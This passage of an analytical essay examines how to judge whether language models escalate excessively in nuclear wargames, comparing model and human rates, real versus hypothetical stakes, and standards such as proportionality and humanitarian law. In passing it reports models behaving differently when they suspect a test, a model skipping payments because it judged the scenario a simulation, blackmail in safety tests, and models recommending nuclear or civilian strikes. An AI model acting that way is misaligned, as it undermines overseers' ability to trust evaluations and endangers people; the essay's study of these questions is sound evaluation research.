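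There are examples of both. In a simulated business described in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip paying customers because they were "part of the simulation anyway". By contrast, *SayDo* (2026), a set of robot-control tests, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the hazardous tasks where it suspected a test and 39 percent of those where it didn't. That comparison has the same flaw as the blackmail one. Anthropic withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on its blackmail scenarios and similar ones. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), it said the model had often recognized the tests, so it didn't trust the results to represent real behavior.

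It is easier to believe that models play fiction aggressively in wargames, because the prompt often says the scenario is fictional and rewards winning. A wargame may also lack an obvious right answer, whereas the blackmail scenario had one that a model on its best behavior could give. In one *SayDo* run, the model considered that the correct response might be to refuse, concluded that it was probably expected to complete the task, and took the hazardous action. A model that thinks a wargame is testing its strategic skill could likewise escalate to pass. Baek and colleagues similarly propose that models sometimes appear to misbehave because they are performing what AI researchers expect to see. Suspecting a test could therefore make a model either more or less aggressive, depending on what it thinks the test is for.

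An experiment could separate these effects by presenting one crisis in four ways, with the same facts, goals and options each time. Half the runs would label it a game and half would present it as live staff work. Within each half, some runs would include signs of a safety test and others would not. Suppose the model recommended nuclear use at these rates:

| | Signs of a safety test | No such signs |
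|---|---|---|
| Labeled as a game | 40% | 60% |
| Presented as live staff work | 10% | 30% |

In this made-up example, the game label raises the rate by 30 points and the signs of a test lower it by 20. A real crisis would have neither, so Mr is 30 percent. A researcher whose game looked like a safety test would get 40 percent, for a stakes shift of −10 points. If the game didn't look like a test, the shift would be −30. A realistic scenario that the model recognized as a test would give 10 percent, for a shift of +20. This model would act more aggressively in fiction and less aggressively when it suspected a test, so the sign of its measured shift would depend on which test the researcher ran.

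The difficult part is making the live version convincing. Researchers can present a model with an apparently real crisis thousands of times, an advantage over those who study people. But models are getting better at spotting tests, so each run would need a check on whether the model took the scenario to be real, preferably by more than one method. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests a way to make scenarios more convincing. GPT-5.2's test-awareness rates were much closer to those in real traffic when the scenarios simulated ordinary use than when they were written by hand.

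Governments that already use models for military staff work could run a more direct test by saving the requests officials made during a real but limited crisis, along with the model's advice, and later giving the same model the same requests labeled as an exercise. Comparing the two sets of advice would give an estimate of how much real stakes change the model's advice in that kind of crisis, although the records would probably be classified.

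## When model escalation can be called excessive

People who call a model's escalation excessive rarely say what it exceeds. They may mean that the model escalates more than people do in the same game, more than leaders would in a real crisis, or more than anyone should. Each of these claims can be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

### Three claims

| Claim | In symbols | Evidence it needs |
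|---|---|---|
| The model escalates more than players | Mg is greater than Hg | People and the model in the same game, with the same options and the same way of counting |
| The model escalates more than leaders would | Mr is greater than Hr | The same, plus evidence of how much people and the model change when the crisis is real |
| The model escalates more than anyone should | Mr is greater than a justified level | A standard that someone has defended, plus evidence that the model would act this way outside the game |

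Only the claim about players can be settled by a wargame alone. Even then, the result applies only to the people who played.

A claim about leaders also has to specify which leaders, because the same rate of nuclear threats could be excessive for one government and ordinary for another. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to advise different nuclear-armed states in otherwise identical scenarios. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States. Some of this may be sound advice. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Jensen and colleagues don't call these differences bias, because that would require "a neutral reference point".

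The claim about what anyone should do requires an argument about values rather than data on people, and most studies of model escalation don't provide such an argument.

### How large a stakes shift would erase the gap

Nobody can measure Hr directly, but a researcher can work out how large the human stakes shift would have to be to overturn a verdict of excessive escalation. If we assume for now that the model would act the same way in a real crisis as in a game, the real excess is the game gap minus the human stakes shift, so it disappears when the two are equal. If only an implausibly large shift could eliminate the excess, the verdict is fairly safe even though the shift is unknown.

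As an illustration, take the 9 percent of human teams that used nuclear weapons in the second scenario of the International Crisis Wargame, and set it beside the share of appearances in which each of Payne's models crossed the tactical nuclear threshold. It is easier to compare these rates as odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, because a rate of 9 percent has very little room to fall. The odds are 0.09/0.91, or about 0.099, for the human teams and 0.64/0.36, or about 1.78, for GPT-5.2. Dividing the second by the first gives

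**1.78 / 0.099 ≈ 18**

| Model | Crossed the tactical threshold | Gap from the human teams | Leaders' odds, as a multiple of players', that would erase the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 55 points | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 70 points | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 77 points | 62 |

The odds of nuclear use would therefore have to be about 18 to 62 times higher among real leaders than among players.

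This comparison illustrates the method and is not an estimate, because the two games differ in more than their scenarios. The human teams wrote one plan and had no opponent, while Payne's models played about 16 turns on average against an opponent that was often escalating too. His count also includes some threats and accidents. The number of turns could explain the whole gap. Under the same crude assumptions as in the SIGNAL calculation, a human team with a 9 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each of 16 turns would use them at least once in 78 percent of games, more often than GPT-5.2 did.

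The answer also depends on which human teams the researcher picks. Among teams with the exploit and no vulnerability, 21 percent used nuclear weapons, and the multiples fall to between 7 and 23. Among teams without the exploit, the rate was zero, so no multiple would be large enough.

If people and models played the same game, though, and the gap really were this large, it would be much larger than the shifts found in most of the laboratory experiments described earlier. Real stakes multiplied the odds of redirecting the shock to a single mouse by 2.7, and divided the odds of buying a juicer, chocolate or a calculator by about 4.5. In the ultimatum game, the highest stakes divided the odds of rejecting an offer by nearly eight. The exception is the money-for-pain experiment, where the shift was very large with the short written version and undetectable with the fullest version. None of these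 behaviors is much like nuclear use, so they give only a rough sense of how large a shift is normal.

History provides a better check. Even five comparable crises without nuclear use put the upper limit on the leaders' rate at 45 percent, below GPT-5.2's 64 percent. For a model this extreme, the historical record could support the claim about leaders without a wargame. Human play is more useful when the gap is moderate, but then a moderate stakes shift can reverse the conclusion.

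### Small gaps

In the Taiwan wargame that Lamparth and colleagues gave to experts and models, most of the differences were much smaller. Among expert teams that had chosen de-escalatory actions in the first move, 65 percent chose aggressive ones in the second. The figure was 73 percent for GPT-4, 85 percent for GPT-3.5 and 86 percent for GPT-4o. These gaps would disappear if leaders' odds of choosing aggressive actions were 1.5 to 3.3 times the experts', which is within the range of shifts that real stakes have produced in laboratories. GPT-4's gap may not be real, because the margins of error overlap (50 to 78 percent for the experts and 63 to 83 percent for GPT-4).

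Greater caution among real leaders could reverse other results. All three models appeared restrained because they chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did. But if real danger made leaders choose this even more often than the models, the models would be less restrained than the leaders. For single actions like this one, comparing models with players can't show whether models are more or less likely than leaders to choose the action.

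The format of the test can also reverse the game gap. Jensen and colleagues asked models single multiple-choice questions about 76 escalation scenarios, and every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers. GPT-5.2 took part in both this study and Payne's. Compared with the same 9 percent figure for human teams, it looks more restrained than people in this format, and its escalation would be excessive only if real leaders' odds of nuclear use were less than about a fifth of players' odds. Leaders' odds could be that low if fear restrains them in a real crisis.

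This comparison is no fairer than the one with Payne's games. The models had to pick one of five options, whereas the human teams could combine several, and many of the 76 scenarios may have been milder than an invasion. The models were also inconsistent: for 24 percent of the escalation prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some of its five runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Running each prompt only once would therefore give a poor estimate of Mg, regardless of whether hypothetical stakes affect the results.

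### If the model changes too

So far the model's own stakes shift has been zero. To relax that assumption, let R be the model's odds of nuclear use in the game divided by the players' odds. Let m be the number by which the model's odds are multiplied when the crisis is real, and k the same number for people. The model then escalates more than leaders when

**R × m > k**

With R between 18 and 62, as in the illustration, the verdict depends heavily on m.

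| Model's odds in a real crisis, compared with the game | Leaders' odds, as a multiple of players', that would erase the excess |
|---|---|
| Five times as high | 90 to 310 |
| The same | 18 to 62 |
| One tenth | 1.8 to 6.2 |
| One fiftieth | 0.4 to 1.2 |

Models' odds of taking an action have changed by a factor of fifty in other settings. In the *VirtualCrime* experiments, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of refusing rose by a factor of 58. If a model's odds of recommending a nuclear strike fell by as much, the whole gap in the illustration could disappear with no change in human behavior. In Anthropic's blackmail test, the odds of blackmail were about 18 times higher in runs where Claude Opus 4 stated that the situation was real, though that belief may not have caused the difference.

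Refusing to help a criminal and advising a president are different tasks, so these numbers shouldn't go into the formula. But they suggest that "the model would act the same way in reality" is a strong assumption. Researchers often leave it unstated, and it could matter as much as any of their assumptions about leaders.

### Do model games count as evidence at all?

Panda and Reddie think it is a "category error" to treat games between models as wargames. They see a wargame as a method for studying human judgment under pressure, with much of its value coming from learning how and why the players made their decisions, often in a discussion after the game. Games between two models provide data only on models, so they offer little evidence of how a nuclear crisis between human leaders would unfold.

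I'd put the boundary in the same place, but the objection leaves most of the question open. "This model escalates too much" is a claim about the model, and model games are a direct source for Mg. Panda and Reddie accept that such games can teach us about models. They also suggest using language models as assistants that help human players think through an adversary's likely responses. Anyone building such an assistant will need to know whether it exaggerates how readily an adversary would escalate.

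By their argument, a tournament without people cannot support the claim about players or the claim about leaders unless the human data for comparison comes from another source.

### Do shared hypothetical stakes cancel out?

A defender of the usual comparison could reply that nobody dies in the game, whether a person or a model is playing. If the lack of real consequences affects both equally, subtracting human escalation from model escalation removes that effect.

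In the formula's terms, this reply assumes that k equals m. If so, the comparison with players correctly shows who would escalate more in a real crisis, but it can still get the size of the difference wrong. Suppose that people use nuclear weapons in 9 percent of games and a model does in 75 percent, and that real stakes halve the odds for both. The rates fall to about 5 and 60 percent, and the gap shrinks from 66 points to 55. An equal drop in percentage points would preserve the gap, but that drop can't exceed 9 points because the human rate can't go below zero.

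There is little reason to expect k and m to be equal, because they have different causes. People behave differently in a real crisis than in a game because they are afraid, want revenge or could lose office. A model's behavior changes because the text it receives is different, or because it stops treating the situation as a test. The best argument for equality is that models learn from human writing, which describes how people behave in both games and crises, so a model might imitate the human shift.

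That is possible, but the available evidence isn't encouraging. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) scored the consistency of models' choices, with 1 as perfect consistency. Qwen's score fell from 0.932 to 0.899 to 0.802 as the prompt multiplied the stakes of some gambles by 10, 100 and 1,000. People's choices usually become less erratic when the stakes are real, whereas Qwen's became less consistent as the stakes grew, though the larger stakes were only described. Removing the payments from the prompt lowered GPT's score by just 0.004. If models respond this differently from one another, the human shift can't cancel out for all of them.

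### Comparing treatment effects instead

Researchers could test whether models and people respond alike when a feature of the crisis changes, instead of comparing their levels of escalation. Treatment effects sometimes persist when the stakes change. *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024) reports an experiment in which people behaved somewhat differently at different stakes, but the treatment effect was very similar.

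Hypothetical play doesn't always show how people would respond to a change if the stakes were real. *Money Talks Poster*, an earlier presentation of Fitzgerald's argument, cites Holt and Laury's gambles, in which larger prizes made people more cautious only when the prizes were real. A model and a group of players could therefore respond identically to a change in the game, while real leaders would respond differently.

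The more serious limit is that agreement on treatment effects doesn't show whether a model escalates too much. Lamparth and colleagues varied the accuracy of the AI weapon, the crew's training and China's attitude. The experts' choices changed detectably only with China's attitude. The same was true of GPT-4o's choices, yet it matched the experts on the fewest individual actions. GPT-3.5 matched them on the most, but its choices also changed with the crew's training. Someone who wants to know whether a model's choices depend on what matters in a crisis might prefer GPT-4o's result, but that result doesn't show how often the model would recommend force.

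The statistical method in *Causal Inference from Hypothetical Evaluations* might eventually help with levels as well. It combines hypothetical answers with data on real choices, and allows for hypothetical bias that differs from one treatment to another. Because it needs some real choices, it can't be used for nuclear strikes, but it might work for sanctions, mobilizations or nuclear alerts, which leaders have ordered many times. A correction that worked for sanctions could still fail for nuclear weapons.

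### Standards that need no human baseline

Even a perfect measure of human behavior might be a poor standard for judging models. In the International Crisis Wargame, just over 30 percent of the teams that had no cyber exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. One team wanted to announce that all its nuclear sites, including submarines, could launch on their own authority if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. A model that gave the same advice would match human players but would still be extremely dangerous.

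A government deciding whether to use a model needs to compare the model's escalation with that of humans, because its alternative is human advice. The claim that a model escalates more than anyone should can be judged by at least four other standards.

The simplest standard is obedience, meaning whether the model's advice serves a leader's stated priorities. In the Taiwan wargame, the president's priorities were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis. Lamparth and colleagues ran the models with and without this list. Including it made GPT-3.5 about 17 percentage points more likely to fire at Chinese vessels, and lowered by 24 points the chance that GPT-4 would hold fire unless fired upon. The models escalated more even though the list included avoiding escalation, but they may have been obeying, because the president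 had ranked protecting service members higher.

Payne's prompts are even harder to obey. One of his two leaders is cautious and lists avoiding war among his main concerns, but in the first-strike scenario Payne warns him that the side that hesitates "faces total annihilation". A nuclear strike could count as either following or violating those instructions. Payne found that each model kept its characteristic style whichever leader it played, which suggests that the profiles had limited influence. The main weakness of this standard, however, is that whoever writes the instructions decides what counts as excessive, so a model that faithfully served a reckless leader would pass.

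Escalation is disproportionate when it does more harm than the goal requires. The clearest test is the scenario in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* where Alpha is certain to win without launching. In English, the launch rate ranged from 0 percent for Claude Opus to 100 percent for four other models, and a rate of 100 percent is alarming even without human data for comparison. Claude Sonnet often rejected the strike as disproportionate when it reasoned in French, while Gemini Pro, reasoning in Japanese, rejected it as unnecessary without mentioning morality.

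This standard works well when the goal can be reached without force. Otherwise someone has to decide how much harm the goal is worth. The study labels a launch "necessary" when Alpha is losing, but the launch is necessary only to win a contest over a fictional resource. Most people would still consider the destruction of a country disproportionate. The output of a model told only to win might also justify a launch as removing the last bit of doubt, as Claude Sonnet's did for some of its launches.

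Law provides more definite rules. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 and counted attacks on civilian targets, which international humanitarian law prohibits. All three models attacked such targets, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. One can object to these strikes without knowing how often generals break the law.

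But the rule about civilian targets governs whom a state may attack, not how far it should escalate. A huge conventional war against only military targets would not break it. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes and specified that they must avoid population centers. Judged only on its choice of targets, GPT-5.2 would do better than a model that bombed one power station.

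The most general standard is expected harm, which weights the deaths from each possible outcome by its probability. Drinkall took a step toward this by scoring actions for simulated civilian casualties. The average score was 28.4 for LLaMA and 17.6 for Gemini, and across the models it rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. An expected-harm standard could show that both models and leaders are too aggressive, which comparing them with each other could not.

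Its cost is that the answer depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose a limited nuclear strike would kill 10,000 people directly and has a chance q of leading to a war that kills 100 million. If the leader holds back, the chance of that war is r. The strike has the lower expected death toll only if

**10,000 + 100,000,000 × q < 100,000,000 × r**

which means that r must exceed q by more than 0.0001, or a hundredth of a percentage point. The direct deaths hardly matter. Two analysts who disagreed slightly about the risk of a wider war could reach opposite verdicts on the same advice, and neither wargames nor history could settle the disagreement. Drinkall, sensibly, does not claim to know the objectively correct response in any of the simulations.

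Like the human comparison, these standards apply to what a model did in a simulation. The claim that it would do the same in a real crisis still depends on how much real stakes would change its behavior.

### How to word a finding

The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) was written for tests of chemical and biological risks, but its rules on human baselines would suit wargames too. A report that uses a human baseline should give the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, and any differences between their test and the model's. A report without one should explain why the comparison wasn't appropriate or feasible and offer another reference point. For a wargame, I would add the players' stakes and, if the report makes a claim about leaders, how large a shift would overturn it.

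All the examples below except the fourth use results from the studies above. The fourth is a hypothetical case in which people and a model played the same game.

| Evidence | Careful wording |
|---|---|
| Models only | "At least one model crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 20 of 21 games. No people played, and some scenarios urged nuclear action." |
| Models and the historical record | "The models crossed the nuclear threshold in most games. Leaders have not used nuclear weapons since 1945, but few of their crises were as severe as these scenarios." |
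| Models and people in the same game | "GPT-4o chose clandestine operations more often than 48 teams of experts did. The experts knew that the crisis was hypothetical, so this may not hold for leaders." |
| The same, with a break-even calculation | "The model used nuclear weapons more often than the players. It would also exceed real leaders unless their odds of nuclear use were at least 18 times the players', assuming that the model would act the same way in a real crisis." |
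| Treatment effects | "GPT-4o and the experts both responded to China's attitude. This does not show whether GPT-4o is too aggressive." |
| A standard without a human baseline | "In English, four models launched in every run where their side was certain to win anyway. We consider this excessive because the strike would kill people without changing who won." |
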